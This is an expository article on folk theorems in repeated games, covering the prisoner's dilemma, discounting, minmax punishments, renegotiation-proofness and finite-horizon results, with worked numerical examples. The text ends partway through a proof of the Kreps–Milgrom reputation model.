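# Folk theorems in repeated games, and what happens to cooperation when players err, care about others or think with limits

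## Repeated games and what a folk theorem claims

In game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, a folk theorem is a result about games that the same players play repeatedly. Roughly, if the players care enough about the future, almost any outcome can be stable, as long as each player gets more than the others could force them down to. Cooperation can therefore be stable without a contract or a court, but so can permanent hostility or an arrangement in which one player regularly exploits the other. Game theorists knew the basic result in the 1950s, and social scientists have since used it to think about cartels, arms control, trade agreements and shared pastures. The mathematician Robert Aumann, who first stated such results rigorously, shared the 2005 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Thomas Schelling, in part for this work.

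### One meeting

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the table, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label these payoffs T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0).

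If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row more in both cases, so Row does not have to guess what Column will do. Column is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Promises made beforehand would not help, because each player would gain by breaking them.

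A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

All this holds only if the payoffs capture everything the players care about. If the payoffs are sums of money, a perfectly rational player might cooperate out of concern for the other's income, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), its background paper for the prize.

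### The same game, round after round

In a repeated game, the same players play one game, called the stage game, over and over, and each sees what everyone did in earlier rounds. Revenge looks pointless in a single meeting, as Aumann told Sergiu Hart in an interview in the EMS Newsletter (2006), but it can be rational for someone who will meet the offender again.

A strategy in a repeated game specifies a move for every possible history of play. Over five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy that responds to the other player's moves must cover 31 situations (one in the first round, two in the second, four in the third and so on), with two choices in each. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, puts the number of strategies at over two billion for each player. Two simple strategies appear often in the literature. Under grim trigger, a player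 cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Under tit-for-tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

To compare one stream of payoffs with another, a player has to weigh later rounds against earlier ones. The discount factor, written δ and lying between 0 and 1, is the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. If a player receives π₁ in the first round, π₂ in the second and so on, the average discounted payoff is

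(1 − δ)(π₁ + δπ₂ + δ²π₃ + …).

Multiplying by 1 − δ puts the total back on the scale of a single round, so a player who gets 3 every round has an average of exactly 3. A player who defects at the start against a grim-trigger player gets 5 once and at most 1 in each later round, so their average is at most 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 5 − 4δ. This is 4.6 when δ = 0.1, which beats a steady 3, but only 1.4 when δ = 0.9. The critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which the threat keeps both players cooperating, lies between these two values, and the proofs give its exact value.

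The discount factor δ can measure impatience. Aumann (2005) explained in his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, that he meant a personal, subjective rate and not only the rate a bank offers. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. If a game continues with probability 0.9 after every round, it lasts ten rounds on average, and a player with no impatience should treat it exactly as a player with δ = 0.9 treats a game that never ends. When both are present, they multiply, so an impatience factor of 0.95 and a continuation chance of 0.9 give a δ of 0.855. The important condition is that the chance of an ending never grows too large. Rasmusen contrasts this with a game that is certain to stop before some fixed date, where the time left shrinks towards nothing and the game behaves like one with a known last round.

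### Threats that players would carry out

In games that unfold over time, Nash equilibrium lets players rely on threats they would not want to carry out. In an example from Aumann's lecture, Rowena chooses between an even division, which gives her and Colin 10 each, and a greedy one, which gives her 100 and Colin 1. At the same time, Colin chooses whether to cancel the division, which leaves both with nothing. If they repeat this game and Colin threatens to cancel forever after a single greedy division, a patient Rowena divides evenly, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if she is greedy anyway, Colin's plan requires him to refuse money forever, which is not in his interest.

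Reinhard Selten's remedy was subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that arise only if someone breaks the agreement. Grim trigger is subgame-perfect in the prisoner's dilemma when the players are patient enough, because neither gains by cooperating alone once both are defecting forever. Tit-for-tat generally is not, as Rasmusen explains. After one defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, so each gets 5 and 0 in alternate rounds. For very patient players that averages about 2.5 a round, so the player who was defected against would do better to ignore it and return to mutual cooperation, which yields 3.

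### Which payoffs are possible

On a graph with Row's average payoff on the horizontal axis and Column's on the vertical axis, the four cells of the table are the points (3, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 1). By mixing the four outcomes over time, the players can reach any point in the four-sided figure with these corners, but none outside it. The points they can reach are the feasible payoffs. An average of 4 each is not feasible. Taking turns exploiting each other gives about 2.5 each, which is feasible but wasteful, since both could get 3.

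Players need some coordination to mix outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, let players condition their moves on the result of a public lottery. Without a lottery, players can rotate among outcomes, but with discounting this may only bring them close to the target payoffs, because earlier rounds count more and each outcome must last a whole round.

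A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Suppose Column cooperates with probability q and Row knows it. Row's best reply is to defect, which earns 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q. This is lowest when Column never cooperates, so Row's minmax payoff is 1, and by symmetry so is Column's. In some games the punisher must randomize to hold the victim to the minmax payoff. Rasmusen reproduces a game in which the victim can earn 1 if the punisher plays either of two moves for certain, but only 0 if the punisher chooses between them by coin toss.

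A payoff is individually rational if it is above the minmax level, though some writers include the minmax level itself. In the running example, the feasible payoffs that meet this condition are those where both players average more than 1. They form a kite, symmetrical about the diagonal, with corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓). Permanent mutual defection gives (1, 1), and permanent mutual cooperation gives (3, 3). The kite covers two thirds of the feasible area. The rest is two triangles, near (5, 0) and (0, 5), where one player would average less than the 1 they can guarantee by always defecting.

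Some of the remaining outcomes are unfair. If both players cooperate in every other round, and Row defects while Column cooperates in the rest, Row averages 4 and Column 1.5. Column would still do worse by abandoning this arrangement.

### The theorem and its name

According to the basic folk theorem, if the players are patient enough, every feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than their minmax payoff is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version, the proof relies on a threat to hold anyone who departs from the agreed play to their minmax payoff forever. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than their minmax payoff, because that player could switch to a strategy that secures it.

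Aumann summed up the result as "Repetition Enables Cooperation", which is easy to overinterpret. He calls an outcome cooperative if no player can guarantee themselves anything better, so mutual defection in every round also counts as cooperative. Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, distinguishes enabling cooperation from enforcing it, and treats enforcement as "an altogether different requirement".

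Aumann told Hart that he chose the name because "its authorship is not clear, like folk music, folk songs". The idea appeared early in several forms. Robert Vienneau's blog quotes a passage from the 1953 edition of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* on how a long series of plays might establish cooperation. Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy future opportunities for agreement. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed repeated play in their 1957 textbook without stating the theorem. Aumann's 1959 paper proved a related but harder result about equilibria that no group of players can profitably leave together. He already knew the simpler theorem, but he told Hart that he had been too young to see its importance and that people then published only a small part of what they knew, mostly results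 a mathematician would call deep. He introduced the name in his survey of repeated games, which, according to a bibliographical note to *Repeated Games* (1985), began as material for a one-day workshop on 10 August 1978.

### What the standard versions assume

The definitions above already contain most of the assumptions, which makes them easy to overlook.

- Each player cares only about their own payoff, and not about fairness or the other player's welfare. Aumann saw this as a strength, because the theory then accounts for altruism, trust and revenge in "selfish" terms. He did not suppose that people consciously calculate in this way; norms that evolved over millennia could lead them to the same behaviour.
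- The players are patient, meaning that δ is close enough to 1.
- There is no known last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish players who share the knowledge of a last round defect in it, then in the round before, and so on back to the start.
- Nobody makes mistakes. Players who intend to cooperate do cooperate.
- Everyone sees exactly what everyone else did, which game theorists call perfect monitoring. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) gives an idea of how much can depend on this. Its test is stricter than the usual one: the same strategies must remain optimal for all high enough discount factors at once. With perfect monitoring a folk theorem still holds. If each player instead gets only a private, noisy signal of the other's move, and the signals are independent, players in the prisoner's dilemma defect in every round.
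- Memory and computing power are unlimited. A player can respond to a history of any length and find the best reply among billions of plans at no cost.
- All of this is common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. That includes the payoffs.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematicians have proved versions of the theorem that drop one or another of these assumptions. These proofs establish what can be an equilibrium, but not which equilibrium players will reach, or whether they will reach one. Because there are so many equilibria, Rasmusen concludes that it is "meaningless" to claim that a particular behaviour arises in a perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game. Rasmusen's earlier paper, *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (1992), showed that perfect equilibrium rules out almost nothing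 an observer might see over any finite stretch of such a game.

Researchers therefore can't refute a folk theorem by watching two players for fifty rounds, but they can check whether cooperation becomes rarer under conditions that, according to the theory, make it harder to sustain. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists such conditions: many players, infrequent meetings, a high chance that the relationship will end, a short horizon, and delay in seeing what others did.

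Researchers use simulations to study which strategies do well and spread when many of them meet, a question the proofs leave aside. In the best-known case, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which tit-for-tat did well. A simulation shows only what survives under its stated rules, and a different mix of opponents or a small rate of error can produce a different winner.

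Laboratory experiments give the cleanest evidence of how people play repeated games, because the experimenter can change either the cash payoffs or the chance of another round while holding the other fixed. But the experimenter does not control how much the participants care about each other, so the game they think they are playing may differ from the one the cash payoffs describe.

Field data, such as cartel records, come from relationships that lasted years and involved real stakes. Researchers control very little in these settings, and they rarely know how patient the firms were or what each could see of the others' prices. The cartels that investigators uncover may also differ from the ones that stayed hidden.

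## Proofs for patient, selfish players who make no mistakes

A proof of a folk theorem specifies a pattern of play that produces the target payoffs and a punishment that makes it unprofitable to leave the pattern. The punishment is the harder part, because it must hurt the offender enough and the punishers must be willing to carry it out.

### Minmax forever

The basic theorem rests on the threat to hold anyone who departs to their minmax payoff forever. Suppose the pattern gives a player v on average, their minmax payoff is m, and the most they could get in any single round is M. By departing they get at most

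(1 − δ)M + δm.

When δ is close to 1, this is close to m, which is less than v, so the player does better to stay. If two players depart in the same round, the others ignore it. This rule never affects anyone's decision, because a Nash equilibrium requires only that no player gain by departing alone.

This proves the theorem only for Nash equilibrium, so the threat may be empty, like Colin's in Aumann's example. Ali (2011) gives a harsher case, "Destroy the World", in *Notes for Economics 200c*.

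| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | 5, 5 | 0, −10 |
| Ann plays D | 6, 2 | 0, −10 |

Ann's minmax payoff is 0, because Bob can play R. Bob's is 2, which he gets from L if Ann plays D. Both are below 5, so the theorem covers a payoff of 5 each. Bob threatens to play R forever if Ann ever plays D. Playing D would earn her only 1 extra, once, so the threat deters her whenever δ is at least 1/6. But if Ann plays D anyway, carrying out the threat means Bob loses 10 in every remaining round when he could get at least 2 by playing L, so Ann has little reason to believe he would do it.

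### Back to the one-shot equilibrium

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder threat. After any departure, the players return to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and stay there. Carrying out this threat is in each player's interest, because each is already choosing their best reply and nothing they do will change how the others play later. Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibria, as Fudenberg and Maskin point out, but his strategies are also subgame-perfect. This threat supports a smaller set of outcomes, because every player must get more than their payoff in the one-shot equilibrium, which can be well above their minmax payoff.

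There are infinitely many histories and infinitely many plans a player might switch to, so game theorists check that strategies are subgame-perfect using the one-shot deviation principle: it is enough to check that no player gains, after any history, by departing once and then returning to their strategy. Ali proves this in two steps. First, discounting makes payoffs far in the future count for little, so if a plan is profitable, it is still profitable when the player departs only finitely many times. Second, if the last of those departures isn't profitable on its own, the player can drop it and consider the one before. Repeating this eventually leads to a departure that is profitable on its own.

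### How patient is patient enough

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the one-shot equilibrium and also gives each player exactly their minmax payoff, so grim trigger combines both threats. Cooperation holds if a steady R is worth at least as much as T once and P from then on:

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which means δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs 5, 3 and 1, the critical discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. The sucker's payoff S does not appear because, as Rasmusen explains, a player who is the first to defect never receives it. In his example, with T = 8, R = 7 and P = 0, the threshold is only 0.125, because a defector gains 1 once and then loses 7 in every later round.

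Grim trigger is unforgiving, and players might prefer a punishment that ends. Suppose they defect for k rounds after a defection and then go back to cooperating. The defector gains T − R at once and loses R − P in each round of punishment, so the threat works if

T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ).

In the running example both differences are 2, so the sum in brackets has to reach 1. With one round of punishment the sum is δ, which is always below 1, so one round is never enough. With two rounds, δ + δ² must be at least 1, which requires δ of at least about 0.62. With three rounds the minimum falls to about 0.54, and as the punishment gets longer it approaches the 1/2 required by grim trigger.

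S does matter if the players aim at something other than steady cooperation, such as taking turns exploiting each other. The player whose turn it is to lose gets 0 and would get 1 by defecting, but expects 5 in the next round. That player averages 5δ/(1 + δ), against 1 from defecting forever, so they can sustain turn-taking when δ is at least 1/4. Two players with δ = 0.3 therefore can't sustain steady cooperation but can sustain turn-taking, with averages of about 3.8 for whoever exploits first and 1.2 for the other. The lopsided deal described earlier, in which both cooperate in every other round and Row exploits Column in the rest, needs much more patience. Column is most tempted to defect in the rounds of mutual cooperation, because defecting brings 5 at once and the deal Column would lose is a poor one.

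| What the players do | After a defection | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| Take turns exploiting each other | Mutual defection forever | 0.25 |
| Always cooperate | Mutual defection forever | 0.50 |
| Always cooperate | Three rounds of mutual defection | 0.54 |
| Always cooperate | Two rounds of mutual defection | 0.62 |
| Always cooperate | One round of mutual defection | None below 1 |
| Cooperate, but Row exploits Column every other round | Mutual defection forever | 0.84 |

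A critical discount factor thus depends on both the arrangement and the punishment that sustains it. For a prisoner's dilemma, "the critical discount factor" usually means the one for steady cooperation under grim trigger.

### Players with no impatience at all

Friedman's threat fails when the target gives someone a lower payoff than the one-shot equilibrium does. In Ali's game the only one-shot equilibrium is D and L, which gives Ann 6, so going back to it would reward her for departing from the target. Fudenberg and Maskin mention two firms that choose how much to produce. Friedman's theorem can't show that the firms could sustain the Stackelberg outcome, in which one produces a lot and the other produces less as a result.

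Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, in a 1976 manuscript, and Ariel Rubinstein, in a 1977 research memorandum, showed that subgame-perfect equilibrium allows every payoff above the minmax level if nobody discounts the future. Their players compare long-run averages, so nothing that happens in a finite number of rounds matters to them. Rubinstein considered that a drawback. His *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* (1979) used a finer comparison, under which one stream of payoffs beats another if its running total eventually gets ahead and stays ahead by some margin, so one extra unit in a single round counts.

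Rubinstein's punishments last just long enough to wipe out the gain from departing from the original pattern. If a player can gain at most G by departing and loses L in each round of punishment, slightly more than G/L rounds are enough, and then everyone returns to the pattern. The punishers may suffer too, so they need a reason to carry out the punishment. If a punisher shirks with m rounds still to go, the others punish the shirker for roughly mG/L rounds, and anyone who shirks from that faces a longer punishment still. Without discounting, the punishments can keep getting longer without limit, because a longer punishment is always worse. Rubinstein concluded that insisting on credible threats changed the outcomes he studied "only marginally".

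### Where discounting breaks the ladder

A result for δ = 1 may not hold even approximately for real players, who are at least slightly impatient. Fudenberg and Maskin found a game in which Rubinstein's kind of punishment fails at every δ below 1.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays C | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Row plays D | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Choosing D harms both players, so C is always the better move in a single round, and the one-shot equilibrium gives each player 1. The minmax payoff is 0, which a player gets by answering D with C. A full folk theorem would therefore have to cover an outcome in which the players average only 0.1 each, by playing C together in 55% of rounds and D together in the other 45%. Returning to the one-shot equilibrium would not work as a threat, because it would make both players better off.

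Suppose Row plays C in a round meant for D, and gains 1. Column punishes by playing D while Row plays C, which holds Row to 0 instead of the 0.1 Row would have averaged. Even if nobody discounts, Column needs ten rounds to wipe out the gain, and loses 2 in each. To make Column carry out this punishment, Row has to threaten 219 rounds of the same treatment. To make Row carry out that threat, Column has to threaten 4,608. Each punishment is at least 21 times as long as the one before.

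Discounting limits how long anyone will punish. A player can always secure 0 a round by playing C, so they won't accept a run of −2s unless later payoffs make up for it. At δ = 0.9999, an average payoff of 0.1 a round afterwards makes up for at most 487 rounds of −2, so the third step of the ladder is impossible. With a higher δ, the ladder still fails, but at a later step.

### Punishing each other at the same time

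Fudenberg and Maskin proved the two-player case by punishing both players at once. After either player departs from the agreed pattern, each uses their minmax strategy against the other for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the pattern. If either departs during the punishment, it restarts.

In the game above, one round in which both play D and get −1 is enough punishment. A player who departs from the pattern gains 1 but gets −1 in the next round instead of an average of 0.1, a loss of 1.1. That deters them if 1.1δ is at least 1, or δ is at least about 0.91. The same condition keeps both players in the punishment, because refusing to play D gains 1 now but brings another punishment round, which lowers their next payoff by 1.1. The offender accepts less than their minmax payoff in the punishment round because play then returns to the agreed pattern.

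The same device makes Bob's threat believable in "Destroy the World". After a departure, Ann plays D and Bob plays R for one round, and then they return to normal play. Bob gets −10 once and 5 in every later round, which averages at least the 2 he could secure by refusing as long as δ is at least 0.8. In general, the proof picks a punishment long enough to deter departures and short enough that, counting the return to normal play, each player still averages more than their minmax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin's Theorem 1 shows that this is possible in every two-player game, for any feasible payoffs above the minmax level, if the players are patient enough. They drew on Dilip Abreu's result that players who discount lose nothing by fixing one punishment for each offender and using it whatever happened before.

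Results for players who are "patient enough" don't determine which payoffs are possible at a given δ. Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed a method for finding them, which Ali sets out for strategies without randomizing. The method treats future payoffs as promises. It starts with all feasible payoffs and keeps those that players can produce by combining some moves today with a promise from the set, such that nobody gains by departing from those moves. It then repeats this step, using only the remaining payoffs as promises. The payoffs that remain after every repetition are exactly those of the subgame-perfect equilibria. In the running example, (3, 3) and (1, 1) both remain when δ is at least 1/2, because the players can promise each other 3 after mutual cooperation and 1 after anything else, and can keep both promises.

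### Three or more players

With three players, mutual punishment may be impossible, because there may be no moves that hold all three to their minmax payoffs at once. Fudenberg and Maskin gave an example in which the theorem fails. Each of three players picks one of two moves, and all of them get 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different moves, so everyone's minmax payoff is 0. But for any δ below 1, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives each player at least 1/4.

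The argument resembles picking socks from a drawer that holds two colours, as Ali remarks, where three socks always include a pair. Each player chooses the first move with some probability. Among three probabilities, two must lie on the same side of 1/2 (or at it), so those two players both choose the same move with a chance of at least 1/2 each, and they both make it with a chance of at least 1/4. The remaining player can join them and get at least 1/4 on average in that round. Now let w be the lowest payoff in any equilibrium. In that equilibrium someone can get 1/4 at once, and afterwards can't be worse off than w, so

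w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw,

and therefore w is at least 1/4. The players could reach that payoff in a single round by all tossing fair coins. When there is no discounting at all, the theorem of Aumann, Shapley and Rubinstein covers payoffs right down to 0, so the set of equilibrium payoffs jumps as δ reaches 1.

The trouble is that whoever punishes gets exactly what the offender gets, so nobody can reward the punishers without rewarding the offender too. Fudenberg and Maskin's Theorem 2 covers games in which payoffs can vary independently. In technical terms the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. The proof goes through three phases:

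1. The players follow the agreed pattern until somebody departs alone.
2. The others hold the offender to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, long enough to wipe out the gain.
3. Everyone moves permanently to a pattern that pays the offender slightly less than the original one, and pays each of the others a small bonus ε compared with what they would get there if they had been the offender.

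If a punisher shirks, phase 2 starts again with that player as the target. Punishments never have to get longer, because a permanent bonus can outweigh the temporary loss from punishing. A punisher who loses 10 a round for five rounds and then gains 0.1 in every later round gains overall once δ is above about 0.998. With ever longer punishments, no δ below 1 was high enough.

Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, showed that this condition is stronger than the proof requires. An equilibrium has to deter only one player at a time, so a proof has to consider only two players at once, the original offender and a punisher who might shirk. It is enough that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that neither player's payoffs are just the other's on a different scale. Three players who divide a fixed sum fail Fudenberg and Maskin's condition, because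 two payoffs determine the third, but they can meet the weaker one. For a wide class of games the weaker condition is also necessary. Quan Wen covered the remaining games by raising the floor to what he called the effective minmax payoff, which takes into account that someone who shares a player's interests may protect that player from punishment. In the matching game that floor is 1/4.

Later proofs follow this plan. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) adds a phase in which players who see only their neighbours' moves pass on the offender's name before the punishment and reward begin.

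### Punishments that depend on a coin toss

When a punisher has to randomize, the other players see only the move, not the probabilities. The punisher will use the prescribed probabilities only if both moves give the same long-run payoff. If one move gives a lower payoff today, later play has to make up the difference. Fudenberg and Maskin did this by letting play after the punishment depend on which moves the punisher chose. The right compensation depends on δ, so all the players have to know δ exactly.

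That is a strong assumption if δ stands for the chance that a relationship will continue, or if the "player" is a firm or a government whose members differ in patience. Blackwell equilibrium avoids it by requiring strategies to stay optimal at every high enough δ, which rules out the fine-tuned coin tosses. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* gives a short proof. The difference in value between two moves is a power series in δ. If a player is indifferent over a whole range of δ, the series is zero throughout that range and therefore zero everywhere, including at δ = 0, where only today's payoff counts. So players randomize only among moves that give them the same payoff today.

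How much this removes depends on the game. In the paper's example, Column can hold Row to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin between moves L and R. But R always gives Column a higher payoff than L, so Column will do this only for a compensation tuned to δ. Without that compensation, the harshest mixture Column will play is L with probability 3/4 and a third move, M, with probability 1/4, which gives Row 3/4. Equilibria that give Row between 1/2 and 3/4 disappear, and the rest of the theorem holds with Row's minimum payoff raised to 3/4. Friedman's equilibria all survive. In the running example nothing is lost, because a punisher just defects, and grim trigger is optimal at every δ from 1/2 up.

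### Why not forgive?

Subgame perfection rules out threats that one player would refuse to carry out alone, but not threats that both would like to abandon together. Under grim trigger, a single defection leaves both players with 1 a round when they could have 3. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argued in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that players who can talk would agree to overlook the defection. If they expect to do that, the threat no longer deters defection.

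They called an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if, among the ways play can continue after different histories, none is better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails because both players prefer the 3s from cooperation to the 1s from mutual defection. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma survives with a different punishment, a penance in which the defector cooperates for a while and the other player defects. The defector gets 0 a round, while the injured player gets 5 and so has no wish to call off the punishment. In the running example, one round of penance followed by a return to cooperation works from δ = 2/3, and two rounds work from about 0.58. Two rounds of mutual defection need 0.62, because the defector loses only 2 a round instead of 3. Every payoff in the kite of individually rational outcomes can be supported in this way if the players are patient enough.

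Other games lose many of their equilibrium payoffs. Farrell and Maskin studied two identical firms that choose quantities and have no production costs, with a linear demand curve. For the firms to share the full monopoly profit, each must get more than a ninth of it. If they compete on price instead, each must get nearly a third. In a version of stone-scissors-paper where the winner gets 1 and a tie pays nothing, only the one-shot equilibrium survives. It pays 1/3 each, although the players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win.

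How far to push this objection is a matter of judgement. If players always ignored the past, no threat would work and repetition would achieve nothing, so Farrell and Maskin let the continuation depend on history as long as the players don't both prefer another one. They also studied a stricter test, which additionally compares an equilibrium with other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibria, and found that in some games no equilibrium passes it.

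### A theorem that allows almost everything

The standard complaint against the folk theorem is that it predicts nothing. Rasmusen illustrated this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose first five rounds mix mutual defection with one player exploiting the other, in no particular order. Suppose the players plan to make exactly those moves, cooperate from the sixth round on, and defect forever if anyone departs from the plan. For patient players, this is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. He concluded that a modeller who finds a convenient equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game must also explain why the players would choose it over all the others.

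Ali replied that if people really do meet repeatedly, a model that gets a single prediction by leaving out the repetition deserves little trust. He would keep the repetition and then choose among the equilibria on some principle, such as efficiency, simplicity or renegotiation-proofness. This seems right, though different principles can lead to different equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin found the same wide range of equilibria in long games with a known last round when players slightly doubt each other's rationality, so the range does not come only from assuming that the game never ends.

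The reasoning behind the theorem also rules out many outcomes when players are impatient. In the running example, a player who cooperates in any round earns at least 1 less in that round than by defecting. In return, cooperating can raise the player's average future payoff from 1 to at most 4⅓. Cooperation therefore requires δ × 3⅓ to be at least 1 − δ. When δ is below 3/13, about 0.23, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

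## Proofs with a known last round or doubts about the other player's rationality

A threat works only if there is a later round in which to carry it out. If players know which round is the last, they have no threat to make in it, and in the prisoner's dilemma this rules out cooperation in all the earlier rounds too.

### Unravelling from the end

Suppose the players in the running example know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 nothing they do can affect later play, so both defect. In round 99 both foresee that they will defect in round 100 whatever happens now, so cooperating brings no later reward and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1. Each player finishes with 100 points when both could have had 300. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

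Empty threats can't sustain cooperation either. If a Nash equilibrium included any chance of cooperation, there would be a last round in which a player might cooperate. That player could gain at least 1 by defecting in that round and every later one. The other player was already going to defect in all the later rounds and has no harsher punishment. So the player would gain by changing strategy, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

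### Certainty about certainty

A rational player defects in round 100. To defect in round 99 as well, each player must also know that the other is rational, because otherwise they could not be sure that the other will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99. In round 98, each must know that the other will defect in round 99, which requires knowing that the other knows they are rational. Each earlier round adds a layer of knowledge, so the argument needs 99 layers by round 1. Common knowledge of rationality supplies all of them.

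The layers of belief in rationality also have to hold after an unexpected move. In *Backwards induction in the centipede game*, Broome and Rabinowicz (1999) discuss a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let it go on. By backward induction, the first player should stop at once. If the first player continues, the second may doubt that the first is rational, or that the first believes the second is rational, and then the argument no longer holds.

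Ken Binmore made a similar objection in 1987. Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, replied with a proof that common knowledge of rationality does lead to the backward-induction outcome in games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, found that the weakest sufficient condition in that setting is for each player to know that the players will be rational at later decisions. Players need not know that earlier decisions were rational, so they can treat an odd move as a slip, though this is harder to accept after fifty rounds of unexpected cooperation than after one odd move. Sobel (1993), in *Backward-Induction Arguments*, defended the backward-induction argument for ideally rational players in the prisoner's dilemma, but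 stressed that it implies little about ordinary, imperfect ones.

The argument against cooperation also requires the number of rounds to be common knowledge. Neyman's *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from this is enough to allow cooperation.

### Stage games with more than one equilibrium

Backward induction gives a single answer in the prisoner's dilemma because the last round has only one equilibrium. Benoît and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that a folk theorem can hold with a known last round when the stage game has several equilibria. Adding a third move, quitting, to the running example shows why.

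| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −1, −1 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Row quits | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the single game, and so is mutual quitting. In a game of 100 rounds, the players can now plan to cooperate for 97 rounds and defect for the last three, and to quit in every remaining round if either departs from the plan. A player who defects in round 97 gains 2 at once, but then gets 0 instead of 1 in each of the last three rounds. A player who defects earlier loses even more. Both players are willing to quit because quitting is the best reply to quitting. Each player averages 2.94 per round, and three final rounds of defection are enough however long the game is.

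The general proof also relies on a fixed number of closing rounds, whose effect on the average payoff shrinks as the game gets longer. It works if every player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game and the usual condition on games with three or more players holds. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) showed that not everyone needs two equilibrium payoffs from the start. In its three-player example, only player 3 does. The threat of the worse payoff can make player 3 accept a move that lowers their own payoff for some rounds shortly before the end, and that move changes player 2's equilibrium payoff from 2 to 1. The others can then influence player 2 too, and players 2 and 3 together can influence player 1. Without discounting, player 2 can receive different equilibrium payoffs only in games of at least five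 rounds, and player 1 only in games of at least 19. If no such chain of influence reaches a player, as in the prisoner's dilemma, that player gets their one-shot payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game.

Benoît and Krishna later argued that cooperation depends on whether the players have something to threaten each other with near the end, not on whether the game is finite. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1996) gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma that never ends, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating with a defector. The discount factor starts near 1 and falls towards 1/2. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 5, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.6, so it becomes impossible from some round on, and backward induction removes it from the earlier rounds. If that payoff is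 4, the minimum is 1/2, the discount factor always stays above it, and the folk theorem holds.

Players can also create a threat by putting money at risk. In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) let each player deposit a sum with a neutral intermediary after every round and get it all back at the end if nobody has departed from the plan. In the running example, a player gains 2 by defecting in the last round, so having slightly more than 2 on deposit deters defection. Players are willing to pay because the others would punish a refusal. But the scheme relies on the intermediary to follow the refund rule, so it brings back some of the outside enforcement that repeated games were supposed to replace.

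### Pretending to be a tit-for-tat player

Laboratory players often cooperate until near the end of a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) asked in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* whether selfish, rational players might do the same. In their model, Column assigns a small probability q to the possibility that Row can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise Row is selfish and rational, and only Row knows which type it is. Players add up their payoffs without discounting. The paper uses sequential equilibrium, which extends subgame perfection to players who are unsure about each other. Each player's moves must be optimal given their beliefs, and those beliefs must be consistent with the strategies wherever possible.

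The proof, with the running example's payoffs, goes as follows.

1. If it ever becomes common knowledge that Row is selfish, backward induction applies and both defect from then on.
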